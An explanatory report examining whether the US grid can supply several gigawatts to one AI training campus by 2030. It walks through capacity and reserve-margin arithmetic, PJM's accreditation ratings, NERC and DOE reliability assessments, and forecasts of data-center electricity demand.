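# Can the US Grid Power a Multi-Gigawatt AI Training Campus by 2030?

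## The question, the units and how the grid is organized

Companies train large AI models in data centers, on tens of thousands of specialized chips that work together for weeks or months. The electricity needed for one training run has grown with the number of chips. Forecasts of AI progress to 2030 usually assume that this growth will continue and, often tacitly, that one developer can get several gigawatts for a single run. Whether the United States can deliver that much power to one campus by 2030 depends on power plants and power lines, and also on contracts, regulators and timing. A campus here means one or more data-center buildings on a single site, run as one computing facility.

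Much of the debate starts from an August 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI. The computation used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI examined whether this growth might be stopped by power supply, chip manufacturing, the stock of data, or a "latency wall", the limit that communication delays place on the speed of very large computations. It found that power would likely be the first to limit growth. It still judged that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030 (one passage gives 2 to 5 GW), but estimated that a training run that stayed on trend would need about 6 GW. By comparison, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, needed 27 MW.

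The US has around 1,200 GW of generating capacity, and 5 GW is less than half a percent of that, but Epoch AI gave three reasons why the national total overstates what one buyer can get. Those plants produced only 477 GW on average in 2023, long-term contracts already commit part of the output of large plants, and many regions were at "elevated risk" of a shortfall. Some of these reasons are better supported than others, and assessing them requires defining a few units.

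### Power, energy and capacity

Power is a rate, and engineers measure it in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or a billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time: a campus that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh), and if it draws 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year it uses 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Running the same calculation backwards yields Epoch AI's figure. American power plants generated 4,178 TWh in 2023, so their average output was

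$$\frac{4{,}178\ \text{TWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} = 0.477\ \text{TW} = 477\ \text{GW}.$$

Nameplate capacity is the most a plant can produce under ideal conditions, and a plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum. For the whole fleet of 2023 the capacity factor was 477 / 1,200, or about 40%. It has hardly moved since. According to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, a reference page of the federal Energy Information Administration, the country ended 2025 with 1,281 GW of capacity and generated 4,429 TWh during the year. That is 506 GW on average, or 39%. (EIA mostly reports what plants can deliver in summer conditions, which differs a little from nameplate.)

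The fleet average hides large differences between kinds of plant. The table gives rough 2025 figures, calculated from EIA's percentage shares and the wind and solar output in EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025*.

| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 (GW) | Average output, 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 99 | 91 | about 92% |
| Coal | 170 | 86 | about 50% |
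| Natural gas | 512 | 207 | about 40% |
| Wind | 154 | 53 | about 34% |
| Solar (utility-scale) | 151 | 34 | about 22% |

The solar capacity factor comes out slightly too low because the divisor is year-end capacity, and developers added many panels during the year. Gas and solar plants have low factors for different reasons. Many gas plants stand idle because demand is low, and operators can call on them when it rises, but solar farms can't generate at night. A new customer could therefore use only some of the gap between 477 and 1,200 GW.

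Capacity and average output are easy to confuse. In *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Lynette Bye writes that the United States "produces" around 1,200 GW, but that is its capacity, which is well over twice its average output of 477 GW. The same plants can produce much more than their average, as they do on hot afternoons. Neither figure is the right measure for a training campus, whose chips need steady power around the clock. The power available to a campus depends on how much its region can produce in the hour when supply is tightest, minus what everyone else is using in that hour.

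Planners measure spare capacity as a reserve margin, which is the capacity beyond expected peak demand as a percentage of that peak. For example, a hypothetical region with 115 GW of capacity and a 100 GW peak has a reserve margin of 15%. If a 5 GW campus that runs constantly connects and no plants are added, it uses a third of the region's spare capacity, raising the peak to 105 GW and cutting the margin to 9.5%. In practice, planners count only accredited capacity, the part of each plant's nameplate capacity they expect to be available when supply is tightest, so a region with a lot of solar can have a large nameplate total but a small reserve margin.

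Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Dividing 86 GW by 5 GW suggests enough power for seventeen 5 GW campuses, but this overstates the supply because solar makes up 51% of the planned additions, batteries 28% and wind 14%. At the capacity factor in the table, the 44 GW of new solar would average about 10 GW, and batteries only move energy from one hour to another.

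Epoch AI's other two reasons rested on weaker evidence in 2024. It inferred that output was already committed under contracts because major consumers buy power that way, but it did not count how much was committed. A data-center company could perhaps buy out an existing contract, as Bye suggests, but the displaced customer would still want electricity, and the region would have no more of it than before. A rich buyer also cannot simply outbid everyone, because state commissions scrutinize what utilities charge. Epoch AI attributed its point about "elevated risk" to one expert it had consulted, and later events have supported that expert in at least one large region. PJM, which balances supply and demand in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, held an auction in July 2026 to secure capacity for 2028/2029 and came up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to National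 Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*.

### How much a campus draws

A "1 GW data center" can mean 1 GW of facility power, which is everything the campus draws at peak, including cooling and electrical losses, or 1 GW of IT power, which is only the part that reaches the computers. In Epoch AI's accounting, Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, draws up to 700 W. The servers and network around it raise that to about 1,370 W of IT power per chip, and cooling and power distribution multiply that by 1.2, for roughly 1,700 W of facility power. At this overhead factor of 1.2, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has about 830 MW for its computers. An older data center with a factor of 1.5 would have only 670 MW.

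Peak and average draw also differ. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, has reported that its data centers use about 60% of their capacity on average, and experts consulted by Epoch AI put the usual figure at 40 to 50%. A utility that promises firm service plans to deliver power in every hour, including the peak, so it has to plan for the most the customer may take rather than the average. Non-firm service is much easier for the system to provide because the grid can cut the customer back when supply or wire capacity is short.

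A 1 GW campus would be unusual but has industrial precedent. Large aluminum smelters, among the largest industrial users of electricity, draw up to about 1 GW each, and one in Australia draws 850 MW. A 1 GW campus would use as much electricity as about 880,000 average American households. A 2 GW campus would use four-fifths of the output of the 2.5 GW nuclear plant next to Amazon's campus in Pennsylvania. A 5 GW campus would need two such plants running at full output all year, and Bye compares its demand to the average consumption of New York City. The closest precedent for 5 GW of computing is probably Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-center hub, where the load was spread over nearly 300 data centers when Epoch AI wrote about it.

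A constant 5 GW load would use 43.8 TWh a year, only 1% of what American power plants generated in 2025. Supplying it is difficult because the whole load is in one place.

### Three grids and many gatekeepers

The contiguous United States has three separate alternating-current grids, so the 1,281 GW is not a single pool. An eastern grid reaches roughly to the Rocky Mountains, a western grid lies beyond it, and a third covers most of Texas. Within each grid, generators spin in step with one another. Only a few links of modest capacity join the three, so a surplus in Texas is of little use to a campus in Ohio. Engineers call these grids "interconnections", but the same word more often means the study, approval and building work that a plant or large customer must complete before it can connect.

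Regional grid operators balance supply and demand across much of this territory. They run wholesale markets and plan transmission, but generally do not own the power plants or the lines. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates six of them: PJM, MISO in the center of the country, SPP on the Great Plains, CAISO in California, ISO New England and NYISO in New York. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, answers mainly to the state's commission. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities do the balancing themselves.

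Utilities deliver the power. According to EIA, investor-owned companies made 56% of electricity sales in 2024, public and federal bodies made 15%, and customer-owned cooperatives made 13%. Other providers, mostly marketers in states where customers may choose a supplier, made the remaining 16%. In some places, one company owns the plants and the wires and sells power to the customer. Elsewhere, a campus may buy energy from one company and depend on another for the connection.

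Whether a campus may connect depends on several bodies. The developer usually starts with the local utility or the owner of nearby transmission lines. That company studies how the load would affect the network, works out which upgrades the load would require, and offers terms of service. State commissions regulate retail rates and terms. The grid operator, where there is one, examines the effect on the wider network and on regional supply. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale rates. Local governments control land use.

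The division of authority between Washington and the states is in dispute. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over the connection of large loads directly to interstate transmission. In June 2026 FERC expressly declined to claim new authority over such connections, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an alert from the law firm White & Case. But it did order the six operators to justify or rewrite their rules for transmission service to large loads, which it defined as single sites with a peak of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kilovolts. FERC found that studies of these requests should take 60 to 90 days, but some operators' studies often take about nine months.

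Power plants, by contrast, connect to the interstate grid under federal rules, so a campus that builds its own plant and ties both to the grid must satisfy two sets of authorities. The limits of federal power were clear again on October 9, 2026, when FERC rejected a PJM plan to cut supply, before grid emergencies, to large loads that lack matching new generation. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reported that FERC found the plan would intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates.

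All this gives the local utility a good deal of power over a project. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) describes a developer's complaint that the Illinois utility ComEd used its monopoly to quash a planned data center. This is one party's allegation, but it could only be made against a company that controls the connection. The rules may change. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM proposed to study large loads and new plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible loads, customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

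### Three questions that often pass for one

Asking whether the US can power a 5 GW campus can mean asking whether the grid alone can supply it with firm service, which depends on spare accredited capacity and transmission in one region. It can also mean asking whether the grid and on-site generation (plants at the campus that serve it directly) can supply it together. This second condition is easier to meet, because the developer can add the missing plants and use the grid for part of the load or as backup. A campus that runs entirely on its own gas turbines shows that a developer can pay for its own power supply, but it isn't evidence that the grid had power to spare.

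The 2030 deadline makes both questions harder to answer. Without it, the answer to both would surely be yes, since the country added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, far more than the 5 GW needed here. Epoch AI estimated that a new transmission line takes about ten years, that a new plant waits five years on average to connect, and that a large transformer takes up to two years to arrive. It estimated that a gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, though permits can add to that. Only four years remain between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, so at the usual pace a campus that needs a long new line will miss the deadline unless work on the line began years ago.

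Existing assessments differ partly because they address different versions of the question. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that campuses of 1 to 5 GW are likely possible by 2030. Bye expects there to be between a handful and a few dozen possible sites for a 1 GW center by then. For 5 GW facilities, Bye thinks one is possible and more than three are highly unlikely, and does not rule out there being none. The chief executive of the utility NextEra, cited by Epoch AI, said that sites for 1 GW exist but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, treats electricity supply as the bottleneck on American AI, whereas Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power need not hold it back if developers pay for their own power plants.

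Epoch AI's 2024 report and Bye's article overlap in their numbers, since Bye draws heavily on Epoch AI, but they differ on how the largest campuses will be powered. Epoch AI doubted that any power station then planned could supply an on-site data center of more than 3 GW by 2030, so it expected the largest campuses to get power from the grid. Bye thinks grid growth will support little more than a handful of 1 GW centers, and expects a 5 GW campus, if anyone builds one, to run mainly on natural gas, with an on-site power plant to avoid the wait for transmission.

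## Reliability assessments: how much firm capacity is spare

Epoch AI expected the grid to be able to supply the largest campuses, and Bye doubted it. Which is right depends on how much accredited capacity each region will have left in its worst hours. Grid planners estimate this every year, but their figures can look contradictory. PJM (2026) expects 182.4 GW of operational capacity in the winter of 2026–27, against a peak of about 147.5 GW, yet its planners calculate a shortfall of 2.7 GW for 2029/30. Demand growth explains part of the difference. Much of the rest arises because the winter total seems to include little allowance for breakdowns in the cold, while the 2029/30 calculation includes a large one.

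### From a forecast peak to a reserve margin

*Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (Rocha-Garrido, 2026), a presentation to PJM's members, sets out the calculation for 2029/30. It starts from a forecast peak of 171.5 GW, and the actual peak is as likely to be above that as below. The planners take the plants they expect to have that year and simulate the year many times, using the weather of 1993 to 2025 and plant performance since 2012. A simulated hour counts as a shortfall if demand in that weather exceeds what the wind and solar farms would produce plus what the other plants could deliver after breakdowns.

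The usual American standard allows shortfalls on one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year on average, though a shortfall need not last all day. In PJM's two latest simulations, the standard corresponded to 0.35 to 0.38 hours of shortfall and roughly 1,800 to 2,200 MWh of unmet demand a year. The average shortfall was therefore between 5 and 6 GW, about what one of the largest campuses under discussion would draw.

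To find the reserve margin, PJM holds the fleet fixed and raises or lowers the simulated demand until shortfalls occur on exactly 0.1 days a year. With 203.0 GW of installed capacity, this happens at a peak of 166.5 GW:

$$\frac{203.0}{166.5} - 1 = 21.9\%$$

PJM subtracts 1.5 percentage points for the help it can expect from neighboring grids, which leaves an installed reserve margin of 20.4%.

There is a second way to express the same requirement. As PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) explains, the installed margin counts plants at their full rating, while the "forecast pool requirement" counts only their accredited capacity. The average plant in the 2029/30 fleet gets credit for 76.68% of its installed capacity, so the conversion is

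$$1.204 \times 0.7668 = 0.9232.$$

PJM therefore wants 0.9232 MW of accredited capacity for every megawatt of forecast peak. For a 171.5 GW peak, that is 158.4 GW, but the expected fleet has 155.7 GW, which is 2.7 GW short. Rocha-Garrido cautioned that this gap does not predict an auction result, because the comparison assumes that all of the region's demand and every listed plant take part in PJM's market.

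PJM needs less accredited capacity than its peak demand, probably because the peak comes in summer, while about 90% or more of the undelivered energy in the simulations falls in winter. PJM rates plants by how they perform in those winter emergencies, when demand is usually somewhat below the summer peak.

A reserve margin means little unless the reader knows how capacity was counted. When PJM adopted its current method of accrediting plants for 2025/26, the accredited requirement fell from 1.0894 to 0.9387 times the peak, while the installed margin rose from 14.7% to 17.8%, according to the parameters PJM published for that auction. Depending on which measure they saw, readers might conclude that PJM had either relaxed or tightened its standard.

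### What each kind of plant counts for

PJM accredits plants by their effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. The method compares a real plant with "perfect capacity", an imaginary plant that never breaks down and never runs out of fuel. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) describes the test. PJM adds a small amount of one class of plant to the simulated grid and measures how much the undelivered energy falls. It does the same with perfect capacity, and the rating is the ratio:

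$$\text{rating} = \frac{\text{fall in undelivered energy from adding the class}}{\text{fall from adding as much perfect capacity}}$$

Suppose the grid is 1,000 MW short in some hour. Adding 100 MW of perfect capacity, which is always available, cuts the shortfall to 900 MW. Adding 100 MW of solar instead leaves the shortfall at 1,000 MW if the hour is before dawn. A plant's rating therefore depends on when the rest of the fleet is short, so it changes as the fleet changes, even if the plant does not.

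This has already happened with solar. The first solar farms on a grid help on hot afternoons, when the risk of a shortfall is often highest. As more are built, the risk moves to the evening and, in PJM, increasingly to winter, when cold spells can keep demand high through the night, so additional panels add little. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* rates solar panels that track the sun at 7% and fixed panels at 6%. Planners use these ratings to account for intermittency. The ratings have little to do with the 22% capacity factor of American solar farms, which also counts output in the thousands of hours when the grid has plenty of power.

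Onshore wind gets 37%, since wind often blows on winter nights. Its rating also falls as more wind farms are built, because the remaining risk of shortfalls shifts to days when most of them produce little power at the same time. PJM gives the example of a cold spell in January 2014, when wind farms performed well on the 7th and less well on the 8th. Adding wind to the grid reduces shortfalls in weather like that of the 7th, so weather like that of the 8th makes up more of the remaining risk. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29* shows wind's rating falling from 41% in 2031/32 to 18% by 2042/43.

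Batteries lose value faster. A 1 GW four-hour battery can deliver 1 GW for four hours or a third of a gigawatt for twelve, which suits a summer evening. In a cold spell of several days, it may be empty by the end of the first day, and if demand stays high overnight there is no spare power to recharge it. PJM rates four-hour batteries at 57% for 2029/30, but its preliminary ratings fall to 42% for 2030/31, 34% for 2031/32 and 19% for 2042/43. These later ratings are non-binding and depend on a vendor's forecast of which plants developers will build and retire. Binding ratings also change. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* lists four-hour batteries at 50%, and its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* lists them at 59%.

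Gas plants can run at any hour, but combined-cycle plants, which recover waste heat to make more electricity, are rated at 75%, and simple combustion turbines at 59%. The main problem is that gas plants fail together in extreme cold. If a hundred plants each broke down 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of twenty or more being out at once would be about one in ten million. But extreme cold freezes equipment at many plants on the same night, interrupts gas production, and raises heating demand on the same pipelines. POWER Magazine reported that NERC, the continent's reliability regulator, has said storing gas at a power plant is infeasible or prohibitively expensive, so the plants depend on fuel that arrives as they burn it.

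PJM credits combustion turbines that can switch to oil with 76% of their installed capacity, 17 points more than those that cannot. The gap suggests that fuel supply matters a lot, although the two groups may differ in other ways too. Across all three gas-turbine classes in the 2029/30 fleet, 85.5 GW of installed capacity counts as about 62.5 GW of accredited capacity. That 23 GW difference explains much of why PJM's apparently comfortable winter surplus isn't available to new customers. Before 2025/26, PJM reduced plants' ratings mainly for their average breakdown rate, then about 5%, and ignored their tendency to fail in the same hours.

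### Backing a flat 3 GW load

A PJM campus that draws 3 GW in every hour with firm service would need 3 × 0.9232 = 2.77 GW of accredited capacity, including the reserve. This is equivalent to 3 × 1.204 = 3.61 GW of installed capacity from average PJM plants.

However, 2.77 GW is probably too low for a training campus. PJM's ratio is based on the whole region's demand, which in winter is usually below its summer peak, while a campus's demand stays constant all year. A constant 3 GW load exactly cancels out 3 GW of perfect capacity, so keeping everyone else's reliability unchanged takes 3 GW of accredited capacity. The table shows the nameplate capacity needed to meet each figure with a single type of plant.

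| Plant | PJM rating, 2029/30 | Nameplate for 2.77 GW accredited (GW) | Nameplate for 3 GW accredited (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 75% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Gas, combustion turbine | 59% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Four-hour battery | 57% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Solar, tracking | 7% | 39.6 | 42.9 |

The 43 GW of solar is more than one and a half times all the solar capacity that PJM expects to have in 2029/30. At the national capacity factor, it would produce about 9.4 GW on average, three times what the campus uses, yet it would only just meet the capacity requirement. Batteries would meet the same requirement with 5.3 GW, although they generate no electricity. The ratings also hold only for small additions, because adding 43 GW of solar, or even 5 GW of batteries, would change the hours in which the grid is short.

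In practice a developer would combine different types of plants. For example, 2.5 GW of combined-cycle gas, 1.5 GW of wind and 1 GW of four-hour batteries add up to 5 GW of nameplate capacity and, at the 2029/30 ratings, 3 GW of accredited capacity. At PJM's preliminary ratings, the same plants would count for 2.78 GW in 2031/32 and 2.57 GW in 2034/35. A campus that was fully backed when it opened would need more capacity within a few years, even if its demand never grew.

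### NERC's ratings and margins

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, enforces reliability standards across the continental United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico, and assesses the supply outlook for each region. Its latest ten-year outlook, the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (January 2026), uses data that the industry submitted in July 2025. NERC found that 13 of 23 assessment areas face challenges in meeting demand over the next ten years, and called the overall outlook "worsening".

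NERC sorts areas into three risk categories. In a high-risk area, shortfalls would exceed the local reliability target or NERC's limits for undelivered energy and hours of lost load. An elevated-risk area meets its target but is likely to run short in extreme weather. A normal-risk area should have enough supply in a wide range of conditions. Moura and Hegerle (2026) told FERC in *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that each area's rating for 2026 to 2030 reflects its worst year in that period, so a red area on NERC's map may not be short now.

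Most of the obvious places for a large campus are in the high-risk category, which includes MISO, PJM, ERCOT and parts of the Pacific Northwest, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Kearney and McLaughlin, in *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*, reported that NERC expects PJM's reserve margin to fall from nearly 30% in 2026 to about 14% in 2030, and MISO's from 11% to 4%. NERC counts capacity differently from PJM, so the 14% is not directly comparable with PJM's 20.4% target. The downward trend is still clear, and its main cause is a demand forecast that includes many data centers that may not be built.

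*Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson of the consultancy Grid Strategies, 2026) argues that the risk may be less severe than NERC's assessment suggests, because NERC gives too little weight to plants that are likely to connect and to imports from neighboring regions, and because load forecasts can overestimate growth. These are reasonable objections, though imports help least when a cold spell covers several regions at once. NERC is also optimistic in assuming that the plants and lines in its projections enter service on schedule and that equipment performs as well as it has in the past.

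The seasonal assessments, which look only a few months ahead, have been more reassuring. For the summer of 2026, NERC expected every area to meet normal peak demand, with elevated risk in only three: New England, Saskatchewan and the northwestern United States (Energy Central, 2026). The industry had added more than 58 GW of capacity since the previous summer. But in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, Larson (2026) reported analysts' warnings that the relief was temporary, with more data-center load due by 2030.

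*Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC also judged the grid better prepared for the winter of 2026–27. NERC warned that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short if extreme weather coincides with pipeline or transmission problems. FERC put more emphasis on the risks. *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (Times Leader, 2026) reports that FERC sees more generation than last year but a smaller margin for error, because data-center demand is growing so quickly.

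The big grid operators' figures show a surplus for this winter. MISO's auction drew 134.7 GW of capacity offers for a projected peak of 113.4 GW, according to T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027*. But a developer can infer little about 2030 from this surplus, because the same capacity will have to cover four more years of demand growth by then.

### The Energy Department's outage study

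The Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report*, published in July 2025, contained the most alarming forecast. The department simulated the grid region by region and hour by hour, using twelve years of historical weather. It assumed that by 2030 peak demand would grow by about 100 GW, half of it from data centers, and that 104 GW of plants that can run on demand would retire. It also assumed 209 GW of additions, but classed only 22 GW of them as firm. In this scenario, average outage hours rose from about 8 a year to more than 800.

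Several states and environmental groups objected to these assumptions. The retirements in particular look too high. *Fern Highlights Long-Term Grid Risks Noted By NERC* (Energy Musings, 2026) recounts that NERC's 2024 assessment expected 52 GW of retirements by 2029. NERC reached 115 GW only by looking ten years ahead and including plants whose owners had not started the formal process of closing them. Owners also change their minds when power becomes scarce and prices rise. According to Rocha-Garrido, withdrawn retirement plans are one reason PJM's expected fleet for 2029/30 grew.

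The department's assumptions on new plants look too low. It counted mostly projects far along in development, so it included few additions after 2026. Developers added 53 GW in 2025 and planned another 86 GW for 2026. Together that is 139 GW, two-thirds of the department's total for the whole period to 2030. Construction is unlikely to nearly stop after 2026, especially with so many customers looking for power.

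The retirements explain only part of the result. In a second scenario, the department kept all the old plants open and still found about 270 outage hours a year, more than thirty times the current level, so demand growth and the shortage of new firm plants are the larger causes. The study is more useful as a warning about what happens if 100 GW of load arrives and almost nobody builds plants to serve it. It is hard to believe as a forecast, because utilities and regulators would refuse to connect the new customers long before outages reached hundreds of hours a year.

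The consultancy Synapse found that reliability projections for PJM depend strongly on how much construction they assume. In its modeling, a faster build-out of what it calls advanced energy technologies cut the expected frequency of outages in 2030 by 97%.

### New plants in accredited terms

PJM's ratings allow a rough estimate of how much of the 86 GW that EIA listed as planned for 2026 is firm. The estimate assumes that all the batteries store four hours of output and that everything other than solar, batteries and wind is combined-cycle gas.

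| Planned for 2026 | Nameplate (GW) | Accredited at 2029/30 ratings (GW) | Accredited at 2031/32 ratings (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Batteries | 24.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Wind | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Other | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Total | 86.0 | 25.8 | 21.0 |

So 86 GW of nameplate capacity counts as about 26 GW of firm capacity, more than half of it from batteries, and as about 21 GW two years later. The estimate is crude because many of these plants will be in Texas and the West. Solar panels count for more than 7% of their nameplate capacity where shortages come on summer evenings, and batteries that last less than four hours count for less than 57%. Even so, 26 GW is small next to the growth in demand. Utility Dive reported that NERC expected the winter peak across its territory to rise by 20 GW from 2024–25 to 2025–26. The 26 GW also has to replace any plants that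 retire.

PJM's own fleet shows the same effect. Between the 2028/29 and 2029/30 calculations, expected installed capacity grew by 6.1 GW, but accredited capacity grew by only 1.4 GW. At the new average rating, the additional plants contribute 4.7 GW of accredited capacity, while lower ratings reduce the accredited capacity of the plants already counted by 3.3 GW.

Texas has added more capacity than any other region, but how much of it is firm is disputed. Life:Powered, an advocacy project of a conservative think tank that favors fossil fuels, gives a pessimistic estimate in *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* (2026). By its count, ERCOT's installed capacity grew by 63 GW between 2021 and 2026, but the output expected during a winter peak grew by only 9.3 GW, while expected demand grew by 13 GW. On these figures, ERCOT's winter margin shrank from 17.5% to 10.1%.

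The argument for the coming winter depends on how much batteries will deliver at the peak. ERCOT raised its estimate from 26% of their capacity to 58%, which keeps the margin where it was. Life:Powered calculates that the margin would be 6.7% with the old estimate. It points out that batteries delivered only about 6% of their capacity overnight during a winter storm in January 2026. But the grid was not short that night, so the batteries had little reason to discharge, which weakens this evidence. Life:Powered concedes that they could have delivered somewhat more. The concern is still sound, because PJM, which gives four-hour batteries almost the same credit as ERCOT now does, expects to cut that credit sharply as winter shortages get longer.

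### Where several gigawatts could be firm

None of these assessments identifies a large region that will have several gigawatts of firm capacity to spare in 2030. In PJM, a new 3 GW campus would roughly double the gap in the 2029/30 calculation, from 2.7 to 5.5 GW, unless the demand forecast already includes it. In MISO, a 4% margin would be about 4.5 GW even at this winter's peak, but that is the reserve, not a surplus beyond it. The Pacific Northwest looks worse. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-11*, an emergency order that Washington State is contesting, cited an estimate that the region needs nearly 9 GW of new capacity by 2030 and had about 3 GW in active development.

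The best prospects are therefore regions that can add firm plants quickly. MISO is one, because its forecast additions are outpacing demand growth, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. This improved outlook suggests that the 4% may already be out of date. Texas is another, because developers build quickly there, provided that enough of the new capacity can run through a winter night. The Southeast is a third, because utilities that own both plants and wires can build for a customer they know is coming. But Hale (2025) reported that one southeastern entity has raised its reserve target to 26%, and at that margin a 3 GW campus needs almost 3.8 GW of installed capacity.

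A region with enough capacity may still be unable to deliver it to a particular place. PJM tests this by comparing how much power each zone would need to import in an emergency with how much its lines could carry. For 2029/30, two zones fail the test: Dominion's in Virginia and ComEd's in northern Illinois. ComEd's import limit fell by 68% in one year, which PJM attributes partly to new data-center load and partly to changes outside its territory. In an area of Maryland that includes Baltimore, transmission upgrades, including a new high-voltage line, raised the limit by 37%. Both changes are far larger than anything in the regional margins, and a developer who looked only at PJM's total would miss them.

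Because a zone is much bigger than a site, passing the import test doesn't mean that the nearest substation can carry 3 GW. Only a connection study can determine that. These assessments also don't examine what happens to the grid when a campus of that size suddenly disconnects, a danger NERC has addressed in a separate alert. They concentrate on the worst few hours of the year. A region with no firm capacity left may have many gigawatts available in most other hours, which matters to a customer willing to cut its draw in an emergency.

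The counts also leave out plants without firm plans when the data came in. NERC's long-term assessment reflects the industry's plans as of mid-2025, so a gas plant that a campus developer ordered in 2026 could be running by 2030 without appearing in it. The assessments are therefore much better evidence of what the existing grid can spare than of what a rich customer could add to it.

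## Demand forecasts and connection queues

The shortfalls that PJM and NERC project for 2030 depend on how much new load arrives, and data centers are the most uncertain part of that load. If the forecasts are right, a training campus will compete with dozens of other very large customers for power plants, equipment and utility engineers' time. There will be less competition than NERC's margins suggest if the forecasts are inflated.

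### Counting projects, chips and utility plans

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utility industry's research organization, forecasts demand by counting projects. For *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) collected state-level data on data centers in operation, under construction and announced. They project that data centers will use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% today. The range reflects different assumptions about how many projects will be running by then, which EPRI sets out in its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

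| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

Data centers' annual electricity use would rise from 177–192 TWh in 2024 to 380–790 TWh. The new range is about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 scenarios, mainly because companies announced or started many projects in the preceding 18 months. The shares of projects assumed to be completed are judgments. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) points out that forecasters have little historical data on many of these new kinds of facility.

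*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research laboratory, uses market researchers' figures for past and expected shipments of servers and AI chips to estimate how many machines will be in service each year, assuming that AI servers last five years on average. It then multiplies that number by the average power draw of each machine and by an overhead factor for cooling and electrical losses. In its reference case, US data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. The range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

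LBNL's forecast depends more on how heavily AI chips are used than on how many are shipped. It assumes that servers training models run at 80% of their maximum, while those answering users' requests run at 20%. Raising the second figure to 30% and assuming that idle servers draw more power adds 133 TWh, while cutting AI chip shipments by 15% removes only 71 TWh. The shipment figures are also uncertain. Market researchers have cut their forecasts of chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half while raising their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips.

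The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), from the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts that utilities and other planners file with FERC. The total is 166 GW of growth in summer peak demand by 2030, about 90 GW of it from data centers. The same exercise gave 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023 and 64 GW in 2024. Some of that increase reflects real construction, but a forecast that grows sevenfold in three years could easily be too high.

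Grid Strategies thinks the 90 GW forecast is too high. In slides for NASEO, the association of state energy officials, it compares the forecast with two benchmarks, one based on chip shipments and the other on data centers scheduled by 2029, which give 60 to 65 GW. Utility Dive reported that one of the firm's vice presidents also criticized "unrealistically high load factors" in some utility forecasts. A load factor is a customer's average draw divided by its peak, so the criticism is that these utilities expect data centers to run closer to their maximum than they really do. In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast peak for the summer of 2027 from about 164 GW to about 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

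### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement between the forecasts comes from using different totals for US electricity demand. LBNL's reference case of 649 TWh is 11.8% of NERC's forecast of total demand, which works out at about 5,500 TWh in 2030. EPRI's medium scenario is 13%, but its figures imply a total of only roughly 4,200 to 4,650 TWh. On EPRI's base, LBNL's reference case would be 14 or 15%, between EPRI's medium and high scenarios.

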